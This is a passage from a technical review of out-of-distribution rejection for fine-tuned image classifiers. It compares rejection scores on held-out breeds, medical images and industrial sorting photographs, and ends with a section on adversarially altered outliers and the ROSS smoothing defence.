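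The study gives no acceptance rates for these tests. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a softmax confidence threshold that accepts 95% of known images would also accept about 47% of images of new dog breeds and 79% of images of new cat breeds. With the cosine layer, the figure for dogs would be about 29%.

An ensemble of five softmax networks raised the AUROC on new dog breeds only from 88.7% to 89.5%. Using entropy instead of confidence with a single network helped slightly more, reaching 90.0% with negligible extra computation. Combining the two gave 90.8%, still below a single cosine network. On new dishes, the five-network ensemble with entropy reached 86.8%, about one percentage point above a single cosine network.

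### Why a shared covariance fails on new classes

Techapanurak and Okatani argue that a single covariance shared by all classes is good enough when outliers lie far from every class, but that detecting outliers close to the classes requires a much more precise model of each class.

Suppose one dog breed has a varied coat, with a variance of 9 along some feature, and another has a uniform coat, with a variance of 1. With equal numbers of photographs, the shared variance is 5. A dog of the varied breed that lies 6 units from its breed's average is two standard deviations out, but its squared distance under the shared variance is 36/5, or 7.2. A dog of a new breed that lies 3 units from the uniform breed's average is three standard deviations out, yet its squared distance is 9/5, or 1.8. The score therefore ranks the dog of the new breed as more familiar than the dog of the known breed.

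Giving each breed its own covariance would fix this example if there were enough photographs. The version in these tests also summed distances from several layers. Early layers mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, which known and new breeds share, so these layers may have added more noise than useful information.

### Held-out classes that ImageNet lacks

The dog result probably overstates how well the classifier rejects new breeds, because ImageNet has classes for four of the five held-out breeds (the Scottish, Staffordshire Bull, Wheaten and Yorkshire Terriers). Gillert and von Lukas listed the fifth, the Shiba Inu, as missing from ImageNet when they chose breeds for their own tests. ImageNet has only five classes of domestic cat, compared with 118 dog breeds, which may be one reason the cat results are much lower. The cat classifier was also less accurate and had fewer classes,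 which could also have lowered its results.

Gillert and von Lukas fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 150 bird species and held out 50 that ImageNet lacks. They did the same with 29 breeds of cat and dog, holding out eight. For cars, they held out either ten whole makes or 24 single models whose makes remained in the training set. They scored images with ODIN, first on the whole photograph and then on a crop around the animal or car:

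| Held-out classes | AUROC, whole image | AUROC, crop | FPR95, whole image | FPR95, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.9% | 82.9% | 81% | 68% |
| Cats and dogs | 82.1% | 85.7% | 71% | 62% |
| Car makes | 89.9% | 94.3% | 55% | 33% |
| Car models | 81.2% | 83.5% | 69% | 62% |

The same whole-image bird classifier accepted only 9% of car photographs. Cropping helped in every comparison because it gives the network a more detailed view of the features that separate similar classes. To crop images without hand-drawn boxes, the researchers located each object from the image regions that most influenced an ordinary classifier, then trained an object detector on those locations. With hand-drawn boxes for the bird's body, head and torso, the AUROC on new birds rose to 86.6%, but the FPR95 was still 66%.

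In the two car rows, a new model from a familiar make was much harder to reject than a car from an unfamiliar make, so the choice of held-out classes strongly affects measured performance. A developer who expects new classes should hold out the ones most easily confused with the known classes, because a random selection may give too favourable a result.

### Known classes under changed conditions

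Techapanurak and Okatani fine-tuned a classifier on Amazon's product photographs of 31 kinds of office objects. Its accuracy was 87.8% on new Amazon photographs, 77.1% on pictures from a digital SLR camera and 73.8% on pictures from a webcam.

A perfect detector of changed conditions would reject every webcam picture, discarding about 74 correct labels for every 26 wrong ones. The developer needs to know how often the classifier is wrong under the new conditions, and detecting the change doesn't measure that.

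Techapanurak and Okatani estimate the error rate from the average rejection score of a batch of recent images:

1. Take labelled images and degrade copies of them in several ways, such as adding blur or noise, at several levels of severity.
2. For each degraded set, compute the average rejection score and the classifier's actual error rate.
3. Fit a small network that predicts the error rate from the average score.
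4. Compute the average score of the recent, unlabelled images and convert it into a predicted error rate. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds a chosen limit.

For food, they used the classifier of 46 dishes and 19 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels. They fitted the predictor on six kinds and tested it on the other 13, which gave 65 test sets of about 1,530 images each, and repeated this with 20 different splits of the corruptions. For the office objects, they fitted it on corrupted Amazon photographs and tested it on groups of 50 pictures from the other cameras. The average gap between the predicted and actual error rates, in percentage points, was:

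| Score | Corrupted food | Office objects, other cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.4 | 10.6 |
| Ten dropout samples | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Cosine layer | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| ODIN tuned without outliers | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| Proxy-A distance | 17.5 | 16.8 |

Proxy-A distance measures how much the images have changed by testing how easily a separate classifier can tell the new ones from the old. It was the worst predictor of error in both tests. Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness, because a corrupted photograph can lie far from the training features and still get the right label. Softmax confidence suits the task better because it depends on how clearly one class outscores the others.

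Mahalanobis distance had the best result on the office objects, but Techapanurak and Okatani consider this a coincidence. Corruptions with the same average distance had widely varying error rates, so the method could easily do badly with another camera.

Using more pictures hardly helped. The gap for softmax confidence was 10.9 points with groups of 30 pictures and 10.0 with all the pictures from each camera. The remaining error therefore comes mostly from the mismatch between artificial corruption and real cameras. A developer who can label 100 of the new pictures would get a better estimate by counting mistakes directly, which would typically be off by only three or four points when the true error rate is 25%. The predicted error rate is more useful as an automatic alarm for when to start labelling.

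### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 rejection scores on three medical tasks. They started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned all the weights, and two of the tasks are about as small as a typical specialised image set:

- The cell task uses the MIDOG images of breast cancer tissue: 451 dividing cells, 724 look-alikes and 1,153 pieces of background. The network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
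- The instrument task uses video frames from gallbladder operations: 2,769 frames that show one of six instruments and 1,891 that show none. The network is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.
- The brain task separates 944 scans of cognitively normal people from 288 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The network is three-dimensional and was pretrained on video clips.

The related outliers were cells from other tumours, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours or scanned by another technique. The unrelated outliers were also medical images, such as heart scans for the brain classifier. The tests used 251 known cell images, 427 instrument frames and 181 brain scans, and the sets of outliers and changed images averaged 6,110, 25,350 and 595 images respectively. The AUROCs for the best score, the worst score and several familiar ones were:

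| Score | Cells, related | Instruments, related | Brains, related | Cells, unrelated | Instruments, unrelated | Brains, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 55.3% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 51.5% | 100.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 90.2% | 37.8% | 100.0% |
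| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% | 32.5% | 78.5% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 84.5% | 34.3% | 69.7% |
| DICE | 54.2% | 53.3% | 26.1% | 79.1% | 22.7% | 23.7% |

DICE computes the energy using only the most influential weights of the final layer. It had the lowest average on related outliers, at 44.5%, while the all-layer Mahalanobis score had the highest, at 96.1%.

The winning score had an advantage because the weights it uses to combine distances from different layers were fitted on validation outliers from the same collections as the related outliers in the test. Lee and Kang showed with ImageNet networks that a score fitted this way can detect which collection an image came from instead of whether it is novel.

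In the cell results, five of the seven sets of other tumours came from different scanners or laboratories than the training images, and the all-layer score separated each of them from the known cells with an AUROC of at least 98.9%. The other two sets came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training images, so only the tissue had changed, and the AUROC fell to 71.5% and 73.8%. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the score relies heavily on changes in image style, which early layers pick up.

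The same score also detected images of the known tumour type taken on two other scanners, with AUROCs of 98.6% and 99.8%. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting such images can be valuable in medicine, where training data is often too limited for a classifier to cope with every scanner. But a hospital that replaced its scanner would have most of its new images rejected, including any that the classifier still labels correctly. It would need to measure the classifier's accuracy on images from the new scanner before deciding whether to keep rejecting them.

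Surgical smoke raises the same issue. The annotators defined medium-smoke frames as those in which the instrument is still clearly distinguishable. The all-layer score had trouble separating these frames from clear ones, and the energy score had an AUROC of only 23.7%. The smoke often covers only background that the classifier largely ignores, so accepting the frame may well be right.

Softmax confidence failed on the instrument task because the classifier was more confident on outliers than on known images. When it predicted "grasper", a common surgical tool, its average confidence was 79% on known frames and 94% on frames from robotic operations on pigs. It also labelled photographs of bowel polyps "no instrument", with higher confidence than on known frames with that label. The label is true of nearly all those photographs, and a class defined by the absence of something can cover almost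 any outlier, so a developer who needs such a class should test it separately.

The instrument results also depend on a single operation, which supplied all 427 known test frames. If that operation looked unlike the four in the training set, its frames would have scored as unfamiliar and lowered every AUROC.

### Industrial sorting

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents 3.1 million photographs of small objects from 444 classes, all taken against the same blue background as the objects fall through a sorting machine. It defines four tasks with between seven and 324 known classes. Each task has four groups of outliers: other foods, non-food items such as glass and stones, unrelated photographs from public collections, and synthetic images.

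The main comparison used two small networks trained from random weights, and averaged the results for each of 22 scores over all the tasks and outlier groups. GRAM, which checks whether products of pairs of features in many layers stay within the range seen in training, did best, with an average FPR95 of 14.0% and an AUROC of 95.5%. Softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 62.3%. RankFeat, which removes the dominant pattern from the features before computing the energy, did worst, with an FPR95 of 91.9% and an AUROC of 44.1%.

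The most relevant results for a small specialised classifier come from the almond task, which has seven classes and about 9,400 training images. Here the researchers also fine-tuned larger networks with pretrained weights, using three random seeds. The test had 2,700 almond images, 190,000 images of other foods, 25,500 of non-food items, 102,100 unrelated photographs and 12,500 synthetic images. The FPR95s for a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were:

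| Network and score | Other foods | Non-food items | Unrelated photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ViM | 23.4% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, GRAM | 36.6% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T, nearest neighbour | 39.7% | 39.1% | 9.9% | 22.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, softmax confidence | 55.9% | 56.1% | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ViM | 53.0% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |
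| ViT-B/16, GRAM | 35.0% | 24.3% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| ViT-B/16, softmax confidence | 80.4% | 80.8% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

ViM and GRAM rejected nearly all the unrelated photographs with both networks, but accepted between a fifth and a half of the objects that a sorting machine might encounter. With a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, GRAM accepted 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts, which look somewhat like almond products, but it also accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, which look less like them.

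Pretraining helped some scores much more than others. For a smaller ConvNeXt, it lowered the FPR95 on other foods from 84.1% to 30.7% with ViM, but only from 83.5% to 59.5% with softmax confidence. GRAM's FPR95 hardly changed on other foods and worsened from 22.4% to 40.2% on non-food items. The results on unrelated photographs may be too favourable to pretrained networks, because that group includes ImageNet pictures.

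Krumpl and colleagues also argue that a food producer cannot afford to throw away 5% of good products, so they report results for a threshold that accepts 99% of known images. In the main comparison, this threshold raised the share of other foods accepted from 35.7% to 54.6% for GRAM and from 68.8% to 87.8% for softmax confidence.

Replacing fine-tuning with CLIP's captions did not work. CLIP classified only 20.3% of the almond images correctly, and 34.7% after the researchers improved the captions. Two rejection scores based on the captions had average AUROCs of about 28%. A method that learned from 16 images per class reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary ResNet-18, and had an AUROC of 75.6%. Pictures of almonds in free fall are rare on the web, so CLIP's training data probably contained very few.

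### Which findings carry over

In both fields, feature-based scores generally did better than softmax confidence and energy, as they did on unrelated outliers. Both research groups suggest that this is because medical and industrial images vary less than ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation in pixel brightness of about 0.15 compared with 0.23, so their features form tighter groups. Images of apple leaves and seedlings photographed from above probably also vary less, so feature-based scores are reasonable candidates for them.

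This advantage does not extend reliably to new classes that differ only subtly from the known ones. On the two sets of tumours from the original scanner and laboratory, last-layer Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 63.7% and 52.5%, compared with 60.2% and 53.7% for softmax confidence. On new dog breeds and dishes, Mahalanobis distance was clearly worse than softmax confidence. The almond task kept the same camera and background, but it does not contradict this, because many of its "other foods", which range from peanuts to sweets, look nothing like almonds.

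Rankings from ImageNet are a poor guide to specialised tasks. Gutbrod et al. and Krumpl et al. both found that methods which adjust the final features or weights before computing the energy did much worse on their images than on ImageNet, where researchers had developed many of these methods. In the sorting tasks, these methods caught up only when the number of known classes rose to 324, so a developer with five or ten classes has little reason to start with them.

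### Deliberately altered outliers

The outliers so far were ordinary images, but someone who wants a classifier to accept an outlier can alter its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. *RODEO* measured how such changes affect several detectors, using everyday photographs, brain scans and pictures of manufacturing defects.

*RODEO* (2025) reports that the mean AUROC of the outlier detector CSI fell from 84.2% to 1.0% over 11 image sets when images were altered. On brain scans it fell from 93.2% to 0.0%. Almost every altered outlier therefore scored as more familiar than almost every known image.

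Rejection scores added to a fine-tuned classifier work differently from CSI, but they are vulnerable too. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) examined 16 scores that developers can add to a finished classifier, and found that most earlier studies had ignored altered images and that the rest had used such different test settings that their results were hard to compare. A high AUROC on a standard benchmark therefore does not show that a score can withstand deliberate alteration.

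Including altered images in training can make rejection more robust, but it takes much more computation and requires retraining the classifier. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a defence called ROSS that leaves the classifier unchanged. ROSS adds a little random noise to each of several copies of the image and computes an ordinary rejection score for each copy. The median of these scores, S_med, is harder to manipulate than a single score.

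ROSS also measures how much the scores vary between copies, because outliers tend to have less stable scores than known images. It uses the median absolute deviation σ, the typical distance of a score from the median. The final score is

S = min(S₉₅, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/σ)

where S₉₅ is the value that 95% of held-out known images exceed and λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. With S₉₅ = 2 and λ = 0.1, an image with a median of 3 gets a score of 5 if σ is 0.05, but only 3.2 if σ is 0.5. An image with a median of 1.5 keeps that score however stable it is.

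The formula implies that the stability bonus cannot change any decision at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known images. The final score reaches S₉₅ exactly when the median does, so the same outliers are accepted with or without the bonus. The bonus matters only if a developer is willing to reject more than 5% of known images.

Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS beat earlier methods by up to 40 points of AUROC on altered images. It also resisted alterations that make known images look unfamiliar, which an attacker could use to block legitimate use. ODIN and a related method resisted alterations in only one direction, either making known images look unfamiliar or the reverse. More noise improved protection against strong alterations but worsened rejection of ordinary outliers.

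The tests under attack used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it is unknown how well the defence works on a fine-tuned leaf or dog classifier. The added noise may harm fine-grained tasks more, since it can hide the small details that distinguish breeds or diseases. The method also needs a network pass for every noisy copy, so 25 copies take about 25 times the usual computation. The extra computation is hard to justify for a dog-breed app, whose users gain nothing by fooling it, but may be worthwhile where someone profits from getting an outlier accepted.
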